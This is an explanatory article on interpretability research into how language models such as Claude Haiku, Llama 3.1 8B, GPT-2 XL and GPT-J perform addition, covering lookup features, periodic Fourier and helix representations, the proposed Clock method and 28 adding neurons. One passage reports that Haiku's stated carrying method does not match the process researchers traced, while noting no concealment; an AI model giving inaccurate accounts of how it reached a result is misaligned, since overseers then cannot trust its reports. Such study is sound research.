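To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features in Haiku itself to the negative of their normal activity. Suppressing the last digit of either number weakened every later step of the last-digit path but left most of the size path intact. Suppressing the rough sizes did the reverse, so the two paths are not a single chain of steps.

When the researchers suppressed the lookup feature for 6 and 9, the model's answer spread over a range of about five numbers. This fits the derivation well, because without the last digit the model has only an estimate, which is precise enough to choose between 85 and 95 but not between 94 and 95.

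Other results fit less neatly. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. With "ends in 9" suppressed, it answered 91, although adding 6 and 6 would give 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. Even 98 is a slight problem for the simple account, because 88 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 8. The researchers explain that other size signals preserved the tens digit, and they found a feature that promotes numbers starting with 9. So "near 92" is only one of several size signals, and some of the others seem more precise. "A rough estimate" fairly describes one path but probably understates the size information available to the model.

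Ameisen and colleagues see their results as broadly in line with the bag of heuristics. Several features directly promote any answer that fits their pattern, and almost none represents the complete answer until the last layers. But the researchers call the arrangement a "graph of heuristics" because simple rules feed into more complex ones, much as indirect rules feed into direct ones in Llama 3.

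### The same feature in tables and citations

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text without a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it in a table of astronomical observations, where the model has to predict the minute a measurement ends. The measurement began at minute 6 and earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts 45.

Lindsey and colleagues found the 6-and-9 feature again in academic citations. One reads "Polymer, 36, 837, 1995", where 36 is the volume number. *Polymer* published its first volume in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. In the citation's graph, five features from the plain sums combine with others that represent journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. When they replaced the 6-and-9 feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to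 1998.

This experiment is good evidence that the lookup feature has a general role. If the model had memorised the citation, it would have given 1995 whatever happened to an addition feature, but the last digit changed exactly as 9 + 9 predicts. The result also complements the finding by Naganna and colleagues that Llama models use a shared set of late neurons for symbols, code and word problems. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work the question of how the model detects that a citation requires addition and selects the numbers to add.

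Haiku can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", it answers 27. In the graph, the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. They also combine with features that detect the upcoming multiplication to activate later features, which use 9 to reach 27. Haiku therefore does at least two calculations in sequence within a single pass, even though it uses parallel paths for 36 + 59.

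### How Haiku explains its answer

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and then asked how it got 95. Haiku answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. To check that the model hadn't changed its method for this conversation, they traced the answer 95 again and found the same features as before.

The model's explanation is a correct way to do the sum, but it doesn't describe the process that the researchers traced. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, who carry digits, but learned to add through training that rewarded only correct predictions. Nothing in that training required its method to match its explanation.

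There is no sign that Haiku had access to its real method and concealed it, so it would be wrong to call its explanation a lie. Haiku gave the explanation after answering, when it could no longer affect the result, so the example doesn't show that written working is generally false. The comparison also relies on an incomplete graph, which can show that the two paths matter but can't rule out carrying somewhere in the model.

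Anthropic's later paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, and a much larger amount of automatic processing. The addition features look like part of the automatic processing, though a single example from an older model isn't enough to confirm this.

### How much the graphs leave out

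Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs describe the replacement model, so a mechanism found in one is a hypothesis about Haiku until an intervention supports it. The interventions on 36 + 59 support both paths, but they change whole groups of features, so they can't confirm each arrow in the graph.

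The method also holds attention fixed, so a graph can show that information about 36 reached the equals sign, but not why the model moved it there. This limitation probably matters less for a short sum than for other tasks, if attention in Haiku mostly fetches the numbers, as it does in Llama 3. A follow-up in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a way to add the contributions of individual attention heads to the graphs.

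The two-path account also depends heavily on people who knew what to look for. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested automatic labelling on about 200 addition problems. The system named 1,885 groups of features, but only 12 of the names referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most of the rest were names like "plus sign" or "year digits", yet these names scored well on standard measures of label quality. It seems that a researcher without operand plots could easily look at the right features and miss the calculation.

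### The same patterns in Llama's neurons

The stand-in network might have produced the neat division into size and last digit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide a check in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* because they traced ordinary neurons. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the same 10,000 sums and estimated how much each neuron contributed to the output for each sum.

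They then scored every neuron on how well its contribution identifies a property of the sum. For the property "the sum ends in 1", the score is the probability that the neuron contributes more on a random sum that ends in 1 than on a random sum that doesn't. A useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A score near 0 is just as informative as one near 1, because the neuron then contributes least when the property holds. For each of the ten possible last digits, at least one neuron scored above 0.9. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 is in layer 21 and scored 0.999.

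The last-digit features also appear in a model from a different company, so they are not an artefact of the stand-in. Automatic descriptions would again have missed them. The description of one neuron that identifies sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents. Another neuron responds when the tens digit is 6, but its description is about Lyndon B. Johnson, who was president for most of the 1960s.

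Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the remainder after division by each number from 2 to 9. They found only two, one for odd sums and one for divisibility by 5. Both properties follow from the last digit. For 3, 7 and 9, every neuron scored close to chance.

This weakens the Llama 3 study's argument that unusual remainders count against column addition. In these additions, the important neurons track only remainders that the last digit determines, so they fit column addition just as well. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Nikankin and colleagues used a looser test to label neurons, and their clearest example, the neuron for multiples of 13, came from multiplication. For addition, though, the case against carrying now depends more on the size features.

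In Llama, Arora and colleagues found many neurons that identify the tens digit of the sum, but their patterns are noisier than those for the last digit. They suggest that these neurons may instead be estimating the overall size of the sum. That doesn't quite fit the scores of the best neurons. A tens digit of 4 covers sums in the 40s and the 140s, which account for 455 and 545 of the 10,000 problems. A neuron that responded to every sum in the 140s and no others would score only about 0.77. The best neuron for this digit scores 0.965, so it must respond to both ranges, which an estimate of overall size would keep separate.

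## GPT-2 XL and GPT-J: numbers stored as periodic features

A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 7 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, which can be described as a wave. Two papers take this approach with older models. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) mainly studies GPT-J. Both found that the models store a number as positions on several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark also argue that the models add by rotating around these circles, and they regard this as an algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics.

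### A number as a position on a circle

A number n can be represented as a point on the unit circle at the angle 2πn/T, where T is a chosen period. Counting up by T moves the point once around the circle. The point's coordinates are cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T). If a pair of directions in a model's running representation holds these coordinates, researchers call the pair a Fourier feature with period T.

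With a period of 10, the numbers 8, 18 and 108 fall on the same point, so the circle shows a number's last digit but not its size. With a period of 2, even numbers sit on one side and odd numbers on the other. With a period of 100, the numbers from 0 to 99 go round once and neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart, so even an imprecise position gives a rough size. Short periods are called high frequencies and long periods low frequencies.

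Circles suit addition because the angle of a sum is the sum of the angles. For 15 + 93 = 108:

| Period | Angle of 15 | Angle of 93 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | Even |
| 5 | 0° | 216° | 216° | Remainder 3 after division by 5 |
| 10 | 180° | 108° | 288° | Ends in 8 |
| 100 | 54° | 334.8° | 28.8° | Ends in 08 |

Each row uses only its own two angles, so a network could compute all four rows at once. It also wouldn't need to carry, because when two last digits add up to ten or more, the total angle wraps around the circle. The circle with period 100 needs no carry from the ones column because it holds the position of the whole number, not just its tens digit.

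The model still has to turn these positions into one answer. A simple way is to give every candidate n the score

s(n) = cos(2π(n − 108)/2) + cos(2π(n − 108)/5) + cos(2π(n − 108)/10) + cos(2π(n − 108)/100).

This formula can be evaluated without knowing the answer in advance, because each term depends only on the angle of 108 on one circle, and those angles come from 15 and 93, as the table shows. A term is 1 when n and 108 are at the same point on its circle.

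| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 107 or 109 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
| 106 or 110 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.992 | 1.49 |
| 98 or 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

With the period of 100 alone, 107 would trail 108 by only 0.002, so a tiny error in the angle could change the answer. The three short periods widen this gap to 2.88. But 108 and 118 fall at the same point in each short period, so the gap of 0.19 between them comes entirely from the period of 100.

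A gap of 0.19 is enough if the model multiplies the scores before converting them into probabilities. If it multiplied them by 20, 108 would be about 46 times as likely as 118. With the same factor but only the period of 100, 108 would be 1.04 times as likely as 107.

The long wave only has to be as precise as Haiku's rough estimate, so the answer would still be 108 if the wave peaked at 111. The numbers 8 and 208 also score 4.00, so a model that uses these four periods needs other information to tell them from 108.

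### Long and short periods in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on addition. They used numbers up to 260 because GPT-2 XL has single tokens only for numbers up to 520, the largest possible sum. They phrased each problem in one of five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." After training on 27,400 problems, the model solved 99.74% of 3,420 new ones.

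Zhou and colleagues first applied the logit lens to every layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the top answer was rarely correct but often within 10 of the correct one. They then looked at what each layer adds to the logits. For 15 + 93, most MLPs give higher logits to numbers close to 108, while the MLP in layer 33 gives higher logits to all even numbers. Attention in layer 40 gives higher logits to numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10. They call it approximation when a layer boosts numbers near the answer, and classification when it boosts numbers that share the answer's remainder.

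To separate the two, they broke the logits down into waves. Any list of scores for the numbers from 0 to 520 is a sum of waves with periods of 520, 260, 173 and so on down to 2. Among the short periods, 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out across the test problems. A wave with period 2.5 repeats every five whole numbers, so, like a wave with period 5, it depends only on the remainder after division by 5. The MLPs also had strong long-period waves, but the attention layers did not. For 15 + 93, the five strongest waves in the final logits were enough to give 108 the highest score.

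When the researchers kept only the wave with period 2 in every layer's output, the model's answers still had the correct parity (odd or even) 99.59% of the time. When they kept only the wave with period 520, the model answered incorrectly more than 96% of the time, but its answers clustered around the correct one.

In the main experiment, the researchers filtered each layer's output to remove the part that would add either long or short waves to the logits. They set the boundary at a period of about 10 and counted 10 itself as short. Without any filter, accuracy was 99.74%.

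| Filtered layers | Accuracy without long periods | Accuracy without short periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

The errors are more informative than the accuracy, because almost any damage to a model lowers its accuracy. Removing long periods from the MLPs made the model miss by amounts such as 10, 50 and 100, but the last digit was still right. Removing short periods from attention made it miss by less than 6. We would expect both results from the cosine example, where 98 and 118 tie with 108 if the period of 100 is removed, and 107 and 109 nearly tie with 108 if the short periods are removed.

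The roles of attention and the MLPs are less distinct than those of short and long periods. Removing short periods from attention alone lowers accuracy by 21 points, and removing them from the MLPs alone lowers it by fewer than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs therefore also carry information about the last digit, though it matters mostly when attention no longer supplies it.

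Zhou and colleagues found similar waves when they fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on multiplication, although it solved only 74.58% of those problems.

### Where the periods come from

GPT-2 XL did not learn these waves from the addition problems alone. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition from random starting values, it reached 94.44% accuracy, but no short periods stood out in its logits. Its test answers were all within 2 of the correct one, so it had learned to approximate sums closely but not to reliably get the last digit right.

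The researchers suspected that the pretrained model's advantage came from its token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first layer. In GPT-2 XL, the number embeddings already contain waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The researchers tested their suspicion on GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. It reached only 53.95% accuracy when trained on addition from scratch. When they gave it the pretrained model's embeddings, kept these fixed and trained everything else from random values, it reached 100% across five random seeds.

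This result shows that pretrained embeddings help a great deal, but it doesn't show that the waves are the reason, since the embeddings also contain other information. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution. It found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, and even in a plain list of how often each number occurs in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger wave of period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe could read the last digit from the transformer's embeddings with high accuracy, while it did no better than chance on the LSTM's.

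A simple example from their proof shows how this can happen. Suppose an embedding is a single number,

e(n) = 5 × (last digit of n) + B × (number of full tens in n),

for n from 0 to 999. If B is 0.03, all numbers that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, and no other numbers do. A probe can pick them out with two cuts. If B is 31, the numbers that end in 7 are scattered between 35 and 3,104, mixed with all the others, and the best linear classifier gets at most 10.9% of last digits right. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because it depends on the average position for each last digit, and those averages are still 5 apart.

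GPT-2 XL's embeddings pass this stricter test. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Fu and colleagues read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 from them with scores of 99.8, 98.4 and 99.4. For 3, 7 and 9, the scores were no better than chance. Llama 3 8B gives similar results except for 3, where it scores 99.8. Each operand's remainder after division by 3 is therefore available in Llama 3, although Arora and colleagues found no neurons that track the sum's remainder after division by 3 in the closely related Llama 3.1.

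Fu and colleagues also found that the periods come from the base in which numbers are written. They trained small networks on six-digit addition in other bases. In base 10, the networks learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they learned none. According to the researchers, the remainders for 2 and 5 together determine the last digit in base 10, and those for 3 and 5 do the same in base 15, but base 16 cannot be split into smaller problems in this way.

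These networks had no pretraining on text, so a network can learn the short periods from addition alone. Whether it does seems to depend on whether numbers span several tokens. With three digits per token, each token of the answer is a sum that starts again from 0 at 1,000. When the whole answer fits in one token, there is no such reset, and Fu and colleagues' results varied with the random seed and the optimizer, the rule that updates the network's weights. With one common optimizer, the network learned to solve new three-digit sums with one seed but not with the other. Zhou and colleagues' result for networks trained from scratch therefore applies to short sums with single-token answers, and may partly reflect their training settings.

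### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each after a short instruction. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They focused on GPT-J because its neurons are simpler than Llama's.

They first looked at how GPT-J represents a single number after its first layer. They found short waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie almost in a straight line. They combined the two in one formula:

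helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)].

The brackets contain nine values. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the matrix C to the model's activity, and it turns these values into a vector of the right length. They call the shape a helix because, with only one period, the numbers would wind round a circle while moving along a line, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Many long periods were strong, and the researchers chose 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

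To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they replaced the representation of the first number with the formula's version of a different number. For example, they might run the model on 20 + 30, overwrite the representation of 20 with helix(50), and measure how much the logit of 80 rises. They compared the helix with the true representation of 50 and with two other approximations. One was a polynomial. The other was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most. Each approximation had nine components. The table gives the largest rise in the correct logit at any layer:

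| Task | True representation | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the true representation. This is more than PCA recovers, even though PCA can choose any nine directions and the helix formula fixes the pattern in advance. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fitting, but it stopped working when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers. Removing the helix from GPT-J's representation of a number did about as much damage to addition as removing the whole representation.

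The helix does worse than PCA on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the representations of numbers probably have further structure that the helix misses, and that other tasks may use it.

They also tested whether a model could add using the straight line alone, without the circles. A line fits GPT-J's numbers from 0 to 99 very closely, with an R² of 0.997 (1 would be a perfect fit). But adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that small errors change the answer, and the period of 100 has the same problem on its own.

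### The proposed Clock method

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices, each at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a new helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, convert this helix into logits for the answer.

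They call this the Clock algorithm, after a method other researchers had found in tiny networks trained only on modular addition, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that those networks also use several circles at once because a single circle gives high scores to the neighbours of the correct answer.

The main evidence is that a helix for a + b appears at the last position. In some layers, its nine components reproduced the model's behaviour better than 27 components from PCA. The MLPs also divide into two groups, as the method predicts. Those in layers 14 to 18 affect the answer mostly through later layers, and those from layer 19 on affect the logits more directly.

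The researchers classed 11 of the 20 most important attention heads as copying the operands and 5 as passing on the sum. These five attend mostly to the last position, take their input from earlier MLPs and output the helix for a + b, which contributes to the answer. Similar heads might explain the short periods in GPT-2 XL's attention layers. Zhou and colleagues' filters show which layers add the last digit to the logits, but an earlier MLP could have computed that digit. If so, GPT-2 XL would be more like Llama, where the MLPs do the arithmetic.

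Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked at 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total. With all other neurons held at their averages, these were enough for GPT-J to solve 80% of the test problems. The researchers modelled the input to each neuron, before its threshold, as

N(a, b) = Σ cₜ t + Σ cₜ,ₜₑᵣₘ cos(2π(t − d)/T),

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, T is 2, 5, 10 or 100, and each wave has its own strength c and shift d. When they replaced the real inputs with these fitted ones, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. The terms for a and b were strongest up to layer 18 and those for a + b from layer 19 on, which matches steps 3 and 4.

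The formula fits well, but it is fairly flexible. It has 27 adjustable values per neuron, and its waves can describe many patterns besides a rotation. The fit is therefore stronger evidence for the claim that neurons read from the helix than for the claim about how they combine two helices into one.

### Answers that are wrong by ten

A poor estimate of size would produce errors of ten, and Zhou and colleagues found many of these errors in several models they had not fine-tuned. Multiples of ten made up 73% of the errors for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM 2, 93% for GPT-J, and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers couldn't look inside the commercial models, so the errors are the only evidence for those.

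Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether missed carries could explain such errors in GPT-J. When the model gave a wrong number, it was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. The answers that were ten too low were not significantly more likely to come from sums that need a carry. The researchers say this falsifies the carry explanation. That is a little strong for a result that only failed to find a significant effect, but missed carries can't explain the answers that were ten too high.

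They think the errors arise in the last step, where the model converts the helix into logits. The most common dominant period in the final logits is 10, so numbers ten above or below the answer also get high logits. The logits also tend to fall as numbers get larger, which would explain why wrong answers are more often too low than too high.

### An algorithm or part of a mixture?

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides the research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp, and places the Clock method in the first. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their results striking evidence that models trained on general text learn complex mathematical algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues had already responded to the earlier work on GPT-2 XL by Zhou and colleagues. They accept that Fourier features matter, but see them as only part of a more complex mechanism in which many kinds of heuristics rely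 on these and other features. They also note that Zhou and colleagues studied a model fine-tuned on arithmetic. This objection applies less to Kantamneni and Tegmark's later study of models trained on general text, and Zhou and colleagues had also found the same Fourier features in GPT-J and Phi-2 after giving them only four worked examples.

Later studies support the finding that models store numbers as periodic features. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik et al., 2025) used a probe built from sine waves to read numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several open models. It also found that imprecise embeddings account for a large share of the models' errors in simple arithmetic. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) found the same 63 leading frequencies in the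 number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. However, models that store numbers in the same way can still add them differently.

Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same neurons. Three waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 that all peak at numbers ending in 8 add up to 3 at those numbers and at most 0.5 at any other. A neuron that adds these waves and has a threshold of 1 would fire only for numbers ending in 8, and Nikankin and colleagues would label it a heuristic. A wave with a long period can similarly pick out a range of numbers. For example, a wave with period 520 that peaks at 165 is above 0.984 only between about 150 and 180.

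The two accounts differ on how general the rule is. In the Clock method, the same rotation works for every pair of numbers, so each neuron is part of one calculation. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron covers some cases and may miss others that fit its pattern. To decide between the accounts, researchers need to find out how the model computes the helix for a + b from the helices for a and b.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate that step. They suspect that the model uses an identity from trigonometry,

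cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b),

but they did not find the calculation in GPT-J. They also note that tiny networks can learn a different method for modular addition, known as the Pizza algorithm, so finding the right circles doesn't settle which method a model uses.

Their results are weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Llama also represents each operand as a helix, but the helix for a + b explains less of the model's behaviour at the last position. They suggest that Llama's more complex neurons let it use other methods. This is slightly surprising, because the identity requires multiplying two values, which Llama's neurons can do directly and GPT-J's can't.

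Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock could be one method in an ensemble. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Kantamneni goes further and says that language models probably combine several algorithms. Nikankin and colleagues propose something similar, although they would call the parts heuristics. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) made the missing step easier to study by identifying 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that compute the sum separately for each period.

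## Llama 3.1 8B: 28 neurons that add in several moduli at once

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find the step that combines the circles for two numbers into the circles for their sum. In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities found neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that perform this step. They were studying questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

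Feucht and colleagues found that Llama works out which month is six months after August by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then mapping 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle, with December next to January, and so could add modulo 12 by rotating halfway round from August.

The model's accuracy suggests that it doesn't answer by rotating around the month circle. On questions up to 24 months ahead, it gets every answer right when the sum is 12 or less, but only 55% right when the answer wraps past December. A model that rotated around the circle would do as well on "four months after November" as on "four months after January".

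### Locating the sum

To find where the model combines the two inputs, Feucht and colleagues searched the 4,096-dimensional running representation for eight directions that carry only the starting month, and patched only those. Suppose the saved run is on "six months after October" and the current run is on "two months after April". If the search has succeeded, copying those directions from the saved run into the current one makes the model answer December, two months after October.

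Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last position, this worked in 93% of test cases for the starting month and 98% for the number of months to add. Just after that MLP, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and directions that carry the answer appeared. The same change happened in the same layer for weekdays, hours of the day and plain sums. The month circle did not reliably appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25, which is too late for it to be where the model adds.

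Feucht and colleagues then copied the answer directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without patching.

Patching the other way gives stronger evidence against addition modulo 12. Copying the directions from "six months after August" into a plain sum makes the model answer 14. Two questions whose answer is March produce different numbers if their sums are 3 and 15, so the model has not yet reduced the sum to a month. The patch also worked in 63% of cases where the model had answered the original question wrongly. For example, patching from "twenty months after October" could make the model answer 30, the correct sum. Many wrong months therefore come from converting the sum to a month after the addition.

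Sometimes the patched model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues call this a "+100 echo", and suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in questions about months because those questions never require it. The circles they found could also explain the echo. Their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 fall on the same point of every circle. If these echoes are counted, the patched model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time.

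Weekdays fit less neatly. Patching between weekdays and sums works best when Monday is counted as 5, but another experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to know how the model numbers the days.

### Moving the answer around the circles

To test whether the model uses the circles, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read a sum's position on each circle. They trained the probes only on plain sums, then used them to change the model's answers about months. For a target sum n′ and a period T, they set the two coordinates to

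10r × [cos(2πn′/T), sin(2πn′/T)],

where r is the original distance from the centre. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer July. Moving the circles to 6 should change the answer to June.

Averaged over all questions, the probability shifted to the intended month. The probes were not trained on months, so this is good evidence that months and plain sums share the same circles. Results on individual questions were less consistent. The method worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

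The factor of 10 is a bigger weakness. Later layers can evidently read the circles when the signal is ten times its natural strength, but other information may matter more at its natural strength. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary for general readers, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

In a follow-up study, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered only 36.3% of their month questions, which had sums up to 96. They trained a small set of added weights to move the starting month and the offset closer to their ideal points on the circles in layer 18. Although this training did not score the model's answers, accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% they got by training on the answers directly.

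But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved circles into the original model, accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training the circles therefore also changed something outside them that the improvement depends on.

### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues looked in layer 18 for neurons that write to the answer directions. For each neuron, they measured

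ω = (length of the part of v within the answer directions) / (length of v),

where v is the neuron's value vector. A random vector would score about 0.06 on the 16 directions for plain sums. They set the threshold at 0.4 by eye, which left 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer's MLP. The same test on the other tasks selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

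They then changed the neurons in layer 18 and left every other layer intact:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% |
| Up to 12 months ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% |
| Up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Up to 24 hours ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

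So these neurons account for most of what layer 18 contributes to a sum. The model still had the MLPs of all the other layers, so the 86.4% doesn't show that the 28 neurons can add unaided. Those other layers probably also explain why the model solves 24.1% of sums without the 28 neurons.

The last column makes sense if the neurons write positions on circles. Reversing a position moves it to the opposite side, so on the circle with period 10 an 8 becomes a 3, and on the circle with period 2 an even number becomes odd. Reversing the neurons therefore adds support for wrong answers, while silencing them only removes support for the correct one.

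The 28 neurons fall into six groups, one for each period. A neuron in the period-5 group is similarly active for sums of 7, 12 and 17, and its value vector points into the circle with period 5. A neuron's activity and its value vector are separate measurements of its period, and they agreed for every neuron.

The neurons in each group together produce a position on that group's circle. For "four hours after 18:00", 18 leaves a remainder of 3 after division by 5 and 4 leaves 4, so the sum should leave 2. Each of the six period-5 neurons adds an arrow to the circle, and the arrows add up to one that points towards 2. The groups for periods 2, 10 and 20 do the same on their own circles at the same time.

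Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that such a step would use the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b), where a and b are the two angles. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two values computed from its input. If one neuron computed cos(a) cos(b), another computed sin(a) sin(b), and they wrote in opposite directions, their combined output would be exactly cos(a + b).

Some of the neurons look suited to this. In questions about hours, one reading of neuron 8887 responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the offset leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Feucht and colleagues found that about 17 of the 28 neurons split the inputs between their two readings like this for months, weekdays or hours. For plain sums, however, both readings of every neuron respond to both numbers. The function σ also distorts one of the readings. So the neurons may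 only approximate the identity, or may reach the right angle by a different combination of products.

The period-2 group has two neurons. Neuron 10297 fires when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and neuron 1712 fires when two even numbers give an even sum. They push the representation in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues silenced both, some of the probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, whose numbers have the wrong parity. The short periods in the cosine example likewise distinguish 108 from its neighbours.

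### Remainders without carries

Engineers have long used a similar way to avoid carrying. Kymn, Kleyko and colleagues (2023), in *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation*, describe a residue number system, which stores a number as its remainders after division by several fixed numbers, called moduli. With moduli of 3, 5 and 7, 20 becomes [2, 0, 6] and 17 becomes [2, 2, 3]. To add them, one adds each pair of remainders separately:

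[2 + 2, 0 + 2, 6 + 3] = [4, 2, 9], which reduces to [1, 2, 2].

This is the code for 37. As with the circles, no addition has to wait for a carry from another. According to *A Reconfigurable and Representation-Adaptive ISA-Based Architecture for Efficient DNN Acceleration* (2026), a paper on chips for neural networks, the absence of long carry chains allows faster and more efficient hardware.

The moduli 3, 5 and 7 share no factors, so by the Chinese remainder theorem their remainders together distinguish 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 numbers, although each remainder has at most seven possible values.

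Llama's periods share factors, so together they can distinguish only 100 numbers, and the circle with period 100 could do that alone. For example, a number that ends in 37 must be odd and leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Six periods of about this size with no shared factors could distinguish around ten million numbers.

The small circles are probably still useful because they add precision to the approximate size that the large ones give, as in the cosine example. Goodfire considers this explanation likely but the question still open.

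The overlap also makes errors less damaging. In the system with moduli 3, 5 and 7, changing one remainder by one turns [2, 0, 6], which is 20, into [2, 1, 6], which is 41. You can't tell a number's size from its individual remainders, so comparing two numbers takes extra work. In Llama, by contrast, a small error on one circle usually leaves the answer close to correct, because the large circles still favour nearby numbers.

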